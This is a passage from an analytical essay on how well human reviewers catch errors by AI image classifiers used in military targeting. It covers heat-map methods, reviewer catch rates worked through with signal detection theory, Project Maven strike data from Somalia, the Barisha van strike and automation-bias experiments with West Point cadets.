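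Gardony and colleagues conclude that the soldiers trusted their own eyes at close range and relied more on the gauge when the figure was hard to see. Relying on an aid in poor visibility makes sense if the aid is good, but this one was least accurate at long range because the simulated estimate improved as the figure approached. The error rates have wide margins, and the interval printed for the 39 percent figure does not contain that figure, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

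Displayed uncertainty has worked better where people had plenty of time and many boxes to check. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct boxes that a detector had drawn around objects in street scenes. Half of them saw borders coloured from blue to red according to how unsure the detector was about where the edges were. This group's finished boxes overlapped the correct ones by 89.0 percent on average, against 88.3 percent for the other group, and took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7. These gains are small, but they came with a clear change in behaviour: people who saw the colours worked more on the doubtful boxes, while the others mostly adjusted boxes that were already good.

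Colours like these have the same weakness as the controller that Lowrance and colleagues proposed, because they steer people away from the detector's confident mistakes. People who saw the colours were less likely to change the boxes that the detector was sure about, so a blue border on the truck could lead the reviewer to check other vehicles instead. The experiment also concerned the position of boxes, and a detector can place a box perfectly around a truck but still label it a launcher.

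### How a heat map is made

A heat map looks much like soft highlighting, but it estimates which pixels drove a label the classifier has already given. One common method, RISE, works with any classifier because it needs only the input images and output scores.

The software makes thousands of copies of the picture and hides different random patches in each. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the score for "missile launcher". For each pixel, it averages the scores of the copies in which that pixel was visible. It colours pixels with high averages red and those with low averages blue.

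A simplified example uses four copies of the truck picture. The score is 0.81 with both the pipes and the cab visible, 0.75 with only the pipes, 0.25 with only the cab and 0.15 with neither. The average score with the pipes visible is (0.81 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.78, and with the cab visible it is (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.53. The pipes turn red because the score stays high whenever they are visible.

Another method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, which contains many coarse grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small increase in each grid would raise the score for the label. It then adds the grids together, weighted by these results, and stretches the sum over the picture. Because a grid may have only seven cells on each side, the red area can spread well beyond the pipes.

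Neither method checks whether the label is correct. On a real launcher the red area would lie on the launch tube, and on the truck it lies on the pipes, which are in the same place and have a similar shape. The two heat maps could look almost identical even though one label is right and the other is wrong. A strange heat map is more informative, because if the red area lies on the sand beside the truck, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that the classifier learned a shortcut.

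Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) show in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that a plausible heat map reveals little. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. For each flagged finding, they calculated how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest, where the evidence for a disease should be.

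They then asked how often a correct flag would score better on this measure than a wrong one in a random pair. With a useless measure, it would do so 50 percent of the time. At the original hospital, the correct flag scored better on the heat maps 48 percent of the time for one network and 52 percent for the other. It scored better on the classifier's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold, 65 and 66 percent of the time. Adding the heat maps to a warning system that already used confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point.

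For one network, the heat maps helped identify wrong flags on the Vietnamese images, but confidence scores helped more. Of the network's flags on those images, 57 percent were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced that to 42 percent, and keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it to 50 percent. At the original hospital, choosing flags by heat map was slightly worse than keeping them all. A rule that an armed force learned from heat maps in one theatre could therefore mislead it in another.

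Chapagai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to doubt this kind of heat map. In many common networks, its cells add up to the label's score, apart from a constant. The map only spreads that score over the image, so it cannot provide an independent check on the score.

This study used an automatic measure, and a trained person might notice things in a heat map that the measure doesn't capture. Tests with people are not encouraging either. *EPIC* (2025) introduced a method that explains a label by showing typical examples of the image parts behind it. Users grew more confident about the classifier's correct answers, but when it was wrong, they judged correctly only 45 percent of the time in one set of images and 29 percent in another. They did about as badly with Grad-CAM. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw maps unrelated to the classifier's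 reasoning became worse at predicting its answers than people who saw no map.

### The periscope and the fishing boat

Most of these marks appear together in a design from *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by HENSOLDT, a German sensor maker, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. In the paper's example, a submarine on a surveillance mission scans the full circle around it with its periscope. The officer's screen has a panorama across the top, an enlarged view in the middle and a panel for threats on the right.

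The software finds three vessels in the panorama and gives each a box with its distance, label and confidence score. It labels two of them civilian. It cannot classify the third as either civilian or military, so it draws a red box around it and opens a warning. The warning shows the scores for both labels and the harm each possible mistake could cause, either to the submarine or to civilians.

When the officer clicks to analyse the vessel, the software logs the click and shows two heat maps in the middle of the screen, one for each label. The threat panel lists the vessel's range, course and speed and assesses the threat under each label. If the vessel is a fishing boat, it poses no threat, but a collision rule applies because it is close and heading for the submarine. If it is a warship, the same movements suggest an attack. The heat map for "military" is red at the bow. The officer zooms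 in, recognises a whaling harpoon there, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive out of its way.

To show that this is technically realistic, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe running a real photograph of a whaling ship through a classifier trained on a database of ships. The top score was 28 percent for "training ship", a civilian class, and the next was 20 percent for "patrol boat", a military one. RISE heat maps linked the military score to the harpoon and the civilian score to the rigging. Both labels were wrong, and the top one was civilian only because the rigging resembled that of another kind of civilian ship.

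The display's best feature is its two competing labels, each with its own heat map. They give the officer a reason to compare explanations, whereas a single label and heat map would have made it easier to stop examining the image. The threat panel shows what would follow from either label.

The enlarged photograph settled the matter because the officer knew what a harpoon looks like. The heat map only drew attention to the bow. An officer who had never seen a whaler might have mistaken the red object there for a deck gun and become more confident in the wrong label.

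The warning also depends on a low confidence score. In the white paper's example, the whaler is a type of ship the classifier had never seen, and the design relies on unfamiliar ships getting low scores. An unfamiliar ship with a high score, like the truck's 0.81, would not trigger the warning. The screens are schematic drawings, and the white paper reports no test with naval officers, so it gives no evidence that the design, though sensible, helps people catch more errors.

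### Showing the unmarked image first

One remedy is to let the reviewer judge the image before any marks appear. Kneusel and Mozer cite an experiment in which radiologists did worse when the marks appeared with the image, again because they missed unmarked targets. When the marks appeared after a first reading, they had little effect, so the delay prevented the harm but also most of the benefit the marks might have had.

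*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that doctors first read the image without marks, that they be able to switch the marks off, and that each disagreement be recorded. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to decide before seeing the AI's advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. It reports that those who decided first were less susceptible to bad advice. The tasks were classroom scenarios with no images, so the result supports the general principle of deciding first more than any particular display.

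A card telling people what to check may also send them back to the picture. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave 56 medical students and doctors 24 chest X-rays with AI advice, which was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that named the region to check and the signs to look for, without a heat map or a confidence score. When the advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer looking at the X-ray. The main results concern where people looked, so they do not establish that the card improved diagnoses. For the truck, such a card might read "check the load bed for a single tube and a lifting arm".

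A first look at unmarked imagery is impractical when searching a wide area, because nobody can scan thousands of square kilometres unaided. It is more realistic once the software has found something. The display could show a cropped image of the vehicle with no label, score or heat map, and reveal the classification only after the reviewer has recorded what they think it is. If the reviewer had typed "truck, pipes" and the software's label was "missile launcher", someone would have to resolve the disagreement.

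This does not completely remove the software's influence. A reviewer who receives a crop knows that the software selected the object, and may expect a weapon before looking. Mixing in crops of vehicles that the software classified as harmless would weaken that expectation and provide a spot check for missed targets, but it would take more of the reviewer's time.

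## How many targeting errors a visual check could remove

The reviewer accepts or rejects the label, however the image is displayed. A short calculation shows how much those decisions could improve a list of targets, but it is much harder to find out whether they do so in war.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 vehicles, 50 are missile launchers and 950 are trucks. A classifier flags 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the trucks. On average, this produces 45 correct flags and 47.5 false alarms, so about 49 percent of the flags are correct.

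A reviewer then looks at the sensor imagery behind every flag and rejects 80 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the correct flags. This removes 38 trucks and 4.5 launchers from the list, leaving 9.5 trucks and 40.5 launchers, so 81 percent of the accepted vehicles are launchers.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If the reviewer rejects only 40 percent of the false alarms, 28.5 trucks stay on the list, three times as many as in the previous example, and only 59 percent of the accepted vehicles are launchers.

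For the general formula, let L be the number of correct flags, F the number of false alarms, c the catch rate, and w the share of correct flags that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of accepted vehicles that are real targets is then:

L(1 − w) / [L(1 − w) + F(1 − c)]

Before the check, the list has L/F launchers for every truck. The check multiplies that ratio by (1 − w)/(1 − c), where w is the share of correct flags the reviewer rejects and c is the catch rate, the share of false alarms the reviewer rejects. If w is 10 percent, the multiplier is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 at a catch rate of 80 percent and 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 at 40 percent. A reviewer who rejects correct flags as often as false alarms has a multiplier of 1, so the list gets shorter but the ratio of launchers to trucks stays the same.

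If a list is poor enough, most of it will still be wrong after a check with a good multiplier. If the district had 5 launchers instead of 50, the classifier would produce 4.5 correct flags and about 50 false alarms. After a check by the reviewer with the 80 percent catch rate, only 29 percent of the vehicles left on the list would be launchers. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven still made ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 errors, and a reviewer who caught 80 percent would leave 200.

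High standards are also hard to meet. If a commander in the original district wants 95 percent of accepted vehicles to be launchers, a reviewer who still wrongly rejects 10 percent of the launchers would need a catch rate of about 95.5 percent.

### Telling launchers from trucks, and being ready to say "launcher"

A reviewer may have a low catch rate because the trucks look just like launchers, or because the reviewer can see a difference but accepts doubtful cases anyway. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on unclear evidence, separates these two explanations.

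Signal detection theory models the reviewer as scoring each vehicle on how much it looks like a launcher and accepting every vehicle that scores above a cutoff. Launchers score higher than trucks on average, but the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to people and automated modules that judge targets. It distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else, from the response criterion, the tendency to favour one answer. A sharper picture or better training can raise sensitivity, but an order to be more careful changes only the response criterion, by moving the cutoff.

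Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell the groups apart at all. Its value follows from two shares:

d′ = z(share of launchers accepted) − z(share of trucks accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The reviewer who catches 80 percent of the false alarms accepts 90 percent of the launchers and 20 percent of the trucks, so d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. For the reviewer who catches 40 percent, d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, about half as much. This weaker reviewer could catch 80 percent of the false alarms by becoming stricter, but would then reject 43 percent of the launchers.

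The best cutoff depends on how common launchers are among the flagged vehicles and on how bad each mistake is. A reviewer who rejects 10 percent of the launchers and accepts 20 percent of the trucks is acting as if rejecting a launcher were about 1.7 times as bad as accepting a truck. If the commander thinks accepting a truck is ten times as bad as rejecting a launcher, the same reviewer, looking at the same pictures, should accept only 48 percent of the launchers and 1.5 percent of the trucks.

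| Reviewer | Launchers accepted | Trucks accepted | Accepted vehicles that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| d′ = 2.12, lenient | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| d′ = 2.12, strict | 21.6 | 0.7 | 97% |
| d′ = 1.03, lenient | 40.5 | 28.5 | 59% |
| d′ = 1.03, strict | 25.8 | 9.5 | 73% |

A high catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence for a display, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same theory to score people who check AI-assisted work. It warns that a test counting only the errors they catch rewards suspicion, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. A fair test of a paired display would likewise need to include real launchers, some of which look odd.

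The AI's label also affects where the cutoff should be. In an example from *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), the best cutoff falls from −0.693 to about −1.321 once the aid gives an alert, so the person should agree with the alert on weaker evidence. In the district, only one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, but about half of the flagged vehicles are, so it makes sense to require less evidence for a flagged vehicle than for one picked at random.

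That stops being sensible when the classifier gets worse and nobody tells the reviewer. If snow raises the share of trucks the classifier flags from 5 to 20 percent, the list has 190 false alarms and only 19 percent of the flags are correct. A reviewer who keeps the old cutoff will accept 40.5 launchers and 38 trucks, so nearly half of the accepted vehicles will be trucks even though the reviewer can tell the two apart as well as before.

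### When the same picture misleads both

The calculation so far assumes a catch rate. An armed force might estimate that rate by showing reviewers a random sample of trucks, but the trucks in the queue are there because the classifier misidentified them. If it did so because the images are blurred, reviewers may well misidentify them too, and the estimate would be too high.

Suppose that 95 of the district's 950 trucks appear in blurred pictures and 855 in clear ones. The reviewer would reject 85 percent of the clear trucks and 35 percent of the blurred ones, or 80 percent of all trucks. The classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of the clear trucks and 32 percent of the blurred ones. That produces 17.1 clear and 30.4 blurred false alarms, the same total of 47.5 as before. The reviewer lets through 2.6 of the clear trucks and 19.8 of the blurred ones, and so catches 53 percent of the false alarms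 instead of 80 percent. Launchers make up 64 percent of the accepted vehicles instead of 81 percent.

A second reviewer helps less when both people are looking at blurred pictures, because most of the trucks that one mistakes for launchers also look like launchers to the other. If each person caught 80 percent of the false alarms and their mistakes were unrelated, 95 percent of the vehicles they both accepted would be launchers. With the blurred pictures, the figure is 73 percent.

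*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats this as a general mathematical problem. It measures the correlation between a person's errors and a machine's, and derives a threshold that determines whether combining their answers can beat the better of the two. A paired display tends to raise that correlation because the reviewer sees the same picture the classifier used. The reviewer can still interpret the picture differently, for example by knowing how a load of pipes is strapped down. A frame from another angle or a thermal image would add evidence that the classifier didn't have.

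Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose launchers and trucks are equally likely at first, and a launcher is three times as likely as a truck to produce the blurred shape in the image. The chance of a launcher is then 75 percent. The AI's label is based on the same blur, but a reviewer who treats it as separate evidence of equal strength will raise the odds to nine to one, or 90 percent.

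*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mistake mathematically. A person who weighs the overlap correctly does at least as well with the AI as either would alone, and does better unless the AI's evidence already contains everything the person knows. People who misjudge the overlap, or trust the AI too much or too little, can do worse than they would unaided. In the model, a more capable AI can even make the team less accurate. Adjusting for trust recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy in a simulation with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one, so telling reviewers how far to trust the AI is only a partial remedy.

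Improving the classifier changes which errors are left to catch. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Anyone who sees the picture can tell a cloud from a school bus. Suppose retraining removes all 17.1 of the district's false alarms that have clear pictures and leaves the blurred ones. Before retraining, the visual check raised the share of correct flags from 49 to 64 percent; afterwards, it raises the share from 60 to 67 percent. The final list is better, but the reviewer contributes less to it, so a catch rate measured with old software may be too high for new software.

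### The launchers that nobody flags

In the original district, the classifier misses 5 of the 50 launchers. The check cannot recover them because it covers only flagged vehicles, and it wrongly rejects another 4.5. The share of launchers missed rises from 10 to 19 percent.

Finding the five missed launchers would mean searching 907.5 unflagged vehicles. If the reviewer inspected them all with the same cutoff as before, they would find 4.5 launchers and mistake about 180 trucks for launchers. The number of mistaken trucks would probably be lower in practice, since unflagged vehicles tend to look less like launchers. A stricter cutoff would reduce it further, but the reviewer would also find fewer launchers.

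Lowering the classifier's threshold would also find more launchers, but it relies on the reviewer to reject the extra trucks it flags. If the classifier flags 97 percent of the launchers instead of 90, signal detection theory predicts that it will also flag about 15 percent of the trucks. The queue grows from 92.5 vehicles to about 189. After the check, the list has 3 more launchers than before but also 19 more trucks, and only 61 percent of the accepted vehicles are launchers. Reviewers would also have twice as many pictures to inspect, and so less time for each one.

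The visual check requires both the machine and the operator to classify an object as a launcher, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. If they searched the imagery separately and either could raise the alarm, there would be fewer misses but more false alarms.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Armed forces have not published catch rates from real operations. The nearest thing to a field comparison is an analysis of American strikes in Somalia by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. It appeared in November 2026 in Shabibi's article for Airwars and in The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). According to Manson's reporting, Maven's software reached Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. The analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after.

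Airwars maintains a database of every known American air and ground action in Somalia since 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), its sources include official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media posts, and military documents journalists obtained through freedom of information requests. The database covers more than the military's own account, but it depends on what people report from places that are hard to reach. The strikes are therefore labelled "alleged", and the death counts used in the comparison are minimums.

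Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 strikes in the earlier period, which killed at least 25 civilians and injured 8. In the later one, it recorded 153 strikes, which killed at least 79 civilians. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm.

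Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The minimum count of civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Had it stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

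Any of several other changes around the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

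It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the later strikes. Kraus relates that the special operators disconnected it at first, so some of the strikes that Airwars counts as "after Maven" may have involved no AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes did. One of the strikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but when Airwars (2026) and The Independent later asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes.

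Even complete records would leave the value of a paired display unknown. According to Kraus, early users mostly added Maven's detections to the programs they already used to watch drone footage, so they had the imagery both before and after the AI labels were added. To measure what the imagery contributes, a researcher would have to compare reviewers who see only the label with reviewers who see the label and the image, under the same rules, and then check their answers against what each vehicle actually was.

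The analysis counts against confident claims that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer. A large improvement might have lowered the share of strikes that harmed civilians, even under looser rules, but the analysis shows no such fall. The other changes could easily have hidden a small improvement or a small worsening.

### The van at Barisha

The public record is more detailed for the 2019 strike on Barakat and his two friends. Maven's software reportedly picked out their van after people had missed it. The van was on a road in the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres from Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, where most American surveillance was focused at the time.

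General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". Barakat told NPR (2023) that the three men had been working at an olive press and that the shortest way to his village ran through Barisha. He said they did not know al-Baghdadi or American troops were there. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, the cousins driving him home, died.

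Parts of the official account weakened over time. In 2019 a defence official said that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on American helicopters, but a declassified 2020 email obtained by NPR said that nobody had fired from it. The Pentagon's report also mentions an explosion that its investigators could not explain, and there is no sign that they visited the site. The account the military gave NPR (2020) included no evidence that the men were combatants, yet the US rejected Barakat's claim. Central Command told NPR that the second review, still unpublished, was supposed to make a "final determination" of the men's status.

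The formula above would count the van as a correct flag, and a reviewer checking the label "vehicle" against the imagery would have confirmed it. If Barakat is right, the error came when people judged the van to be hostile. Flagging the van could have saved American troops if it had carried fighters, but exposed the men to a human mistake if they were labourers.

There is no public record of what the commander saw on a screen and for how long, or whether anyone doubted the threat, so it is unclear whether a paired display would have helped or whether the people involved already had one and misread it. One strike is also too little evidence to estimate how often such detections lead to mistakes.

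### The case for fewer mistaken strikes

People who worked on Maven have argued that AI would make such mistakes rarer. Kraus cites a LinkedIn post in which one team member wrote that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. The strike did not involve Maven. Another team member, who had seen American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that the machine "can't be worse than a human".

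The last claim is too strong. Human analysts beat Maven in the 2024 tests, and the Brennan Center cites reports from the same year that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank only 30 percent of the time in snow. Nobody can know what the software would have marked in the Kabul strike, and a box around a person or a car would not have shown whether either was a threat. A Google engineer who opposed Maven complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how".

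Software can find civilians whom people miss or notice late. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven detected a farmer crossing a field in less than a second. If an analyst notices 80 percent of bystanders, software notices 70 percent, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6 percent. Either one can raise the alarm, and a false alert usually causes a delay rather than a death. The benefit shrinks if trees hide the same people from both.

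Palantir's engineers make a similar case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. One of their tools searches the military's No Strike List, and any data the user adds, for schools, hospitals and other sites within a chosen distance of a proposed target. Another uses AI to detect civilians in the area, and a person confirms or rejects each detection. Both add information that a picture of the target may lack. The article gives no figures on how many mistaken strikes the tools have prevented, and Palantir has an interest in selling them.

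Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record. But she sees a tension between the speed it offers and the time needed to examine who lives and works around a target. A Lawfare article about the bombing of an Iranian school that killed at least 175 people blames a flawed process for selecting targets and argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce harm. On that view, the software's effect depends on how commanders use the time and information it gives them.

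If a force uses better targeting to strike more often, total harm can rise even as each strike becomes more accurate. Suppose a force makes 50 strikes and 19 percent of them hit the wrong vehicle, as in the worked example. Better software and checks then cut the error rate to 10 percent, but the force now makes 120 strikes. Wrong strikes rise from 9.5 to 12. An official at the NGA told Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast and would allow the US to hit 5,000 targets a day. At that pace, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 50 mistaken strikes a day.

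## How often people correct a wrong AI answer they can check by eye

The calculations so far depend on an assumed catch rate. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, expresses the common view that operators of classifiers that identify enemy vehicles may be uncertain in the moment but can, "in principle at least", verify the answer. Several experiments have measured how often people correct a wrong answer when they have enough evidence to see that it is wrong. Depending on the experiment, people failed to correct it in about one case in twenty to three in four.

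### The West Point experiment

The experiment closest to a military visual check is in the same paper where Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took a test in which they classified aircraft as friendly or enemy. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, they kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

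Whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy depended on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Each person did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten scored rounds. In each scored round, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and answer "friendly" or "enemy".

People then saw a message with advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The message also reminded them of their first answer, which they could keep or change. In some rounds they received no advice, and their first answer was final.

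The researchers measured errors in the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to tell whether the advice was right. In some of the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure.

Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The paper calls this automation bias. It classes another 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's as algorithm aversion. These percentages are easy to misread as showing that people hardly ever accept wrong AI advice and reject correct advice almost half the time.

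### What the percentages measure

The cadets' 3.9 percent is 20 errors in 516 trials. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier trials, and four of the nine versions of the experiment involved AI advice, so about 524 of those trials should have included it. The 516 must therefore include trials with both right and wrong advice. Cadets could follow wrong advice only when the advice was wrong, so a better denominator is the roughly 258 trials in which it was.

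Cadets made 20 errors in the 258 trials where the AI's advice was wrong, or about 8 percent. The public made 143 errors in roughly 796 such trials, or 18 percent. A statistical model that Kahn and colleagues fitted only to trials with wrong advice gives nearly the same error rates, 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

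The aversion figures have a more serious problem: they appear to count people who already agreed with correct advice as rejecting it. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so someone who answered "enemy", was advised "enemy" and kept that answer would not count. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice 229 times, which is 89 percent of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice. That rate is implausibly high, and cadets had probably already given the right answer in many of those trials.

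The published counts do not separate agreement from refusal, but the practice rounds allow a rough estimate. Cadets got 77 percent of those rounds right. If their first answers in the easier scored rounds were equally good, the 516 trials would divide like this:

| AI advice | Cadet's first answer | Trials | Changed to match the advice | Kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 199 | 20 | 179 |
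| Wrong | Wrong | 59 | Already matched | 59 |
| Right | Right | 199 | Already matched | 199 |
| Right | Wrong | 59 | 29 | 30 |

On this estimate, cadets refused correct advice in 30 trials, and the other 199 "rejections" were cases where they agreed with the advice. When advice contradicted them, they accepted it about half the time if it was correct and only 10 percent of the time if it was wrong. That would make them fairly good at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

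The estimate is lower if it counts only trials where the cadet ended with the right answer, which happened in 179 of the 258 trials with wrong advice, or 69 percent. In 59 trials the cadet and the AI made the same mistake, so the cadet had no reason to reconsider, but the paper's coding apparently counts these as correct rejections of wrong advice. The 69 percent figure is the nearest equivalent to the catch rate in the worked example, although it mixes false alarms with enemy aircraft that the AI called friendly.

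The true figure could be higher, since the cadets may have done better in the scored rounds than in practice. But if the paper does count agreements as rejections, at most 229 of the 258 first answers in each half of the table can have been right. Subtracting the 20 that cadets then changed leaves at most 209, or about 81 percent. For the public, the maximum is 72 percent, and the estimate based on practice scores is only 34 percent. Reading "3.9 percent" to mean that cadets caught 96 percent of the machine's errors would greatly overstate how many they caught.

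### Why the cadets did better

The public's practice score was 52 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50, so many of these people could not find the answer in the picture even without a deadline. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. Cadets were much better at the task, which could explain part of the gap.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may be responsible. Cadets did have more background in AI, scoring 0.41 on an index from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree.

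The researchers' model gives this explanation little support. Being a cadet was the only factor in it that predicted who would follow wrong advice. AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex did not. The cause could be military training, but it could also be how West Point selects its students or the effort they put in. The cadets volunteered in return for a tiny course bonus, and fewer than half of those invited completed the test.

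The three-year gap between the samples is another possible cause. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. But chatbots came into wide use in those years, and by 2025 many cadets had probably seen one give a confident wrong answer. A new public sample from 2025 would have made the comparison much stronger.

The adviser's description affected cadets more than the public. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was "extensively" tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training. For the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as these, so the comparisons are more reliable than the levels.)

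The researchers regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. It was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but it could not help them, because the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever description they were given. Advice that is right half the time is worthless when there are only two answers, so people who ignored all of it would have lost nothing. Even a genuine refusal of correct advice therefore did not show poor judgement of this aid.

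The experiment also differs from a real visual check in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. The aircraft were simple drawings, and people had a guide to the features that mattered. No such guide separates every launcher from every truck carrying pipes. The paper's sample advice screen shows the advice, the earlier answer and two buttons but no aircraft, so people apparently had to decide from memory. A paired display would keep the picture in view. Cadets have less practice with imagery than working analysts, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Every round presented an aircraft to judge, so the experiment could not test whether people notice a target when the system gives no alert.

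### Whether knowing about AI helps

The public sample came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to strike a balance. This expected pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

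The results had roughly the predicted shape. After AI advice, people with the least AI background had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. When people were grouped by familiarity with AI, measured by whether they had heard or read about it, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent.

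However, these figures measure how often people changed their answers, which is a poor guide to how often they made mistakes, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the aid well. A switching rate of 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice too. The far end of the curve also depends on few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the index and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on the two AI quiz questions.

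A chart in the appendix is more useful because it covers only changes that corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share that were corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. Knowing about AI may therefore help people decide which advice to accept. This is weak evidence that a training course would help, though, because people who know about AI probably differ from others in many ways, and the West Point model showed no such benefit.

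Skill at the task is more likely to protect people from accepting a wrong answer. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. A reviewer who can confidently recognise a launch tube has less need to defer to the label. But confidence can also make people refuse good advice, and switching rates don't show how often that happened.

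### More accurate machines and less careful users

The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong half the time, and people received no feedback on it. A fielded classifier should be more accurate, and its users will see it being right for weeks. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear research centre, summarises experiments designed with nuclear inspectors in mind. They tested how people's checking changes as the machine becomes more accurate.

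In the main task, people searched a cloudy grey image for a letter T with a perfectly centred crossbar among shapes whose crossbars were slightly off centre. Without help, they were right about 79 percent of the time. The researchers then added boxes that supposedly came from a computer model, which was right in 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 95 percent of cases. Even the 50 percent version improved overall performance, and more accurate versions improved it more.

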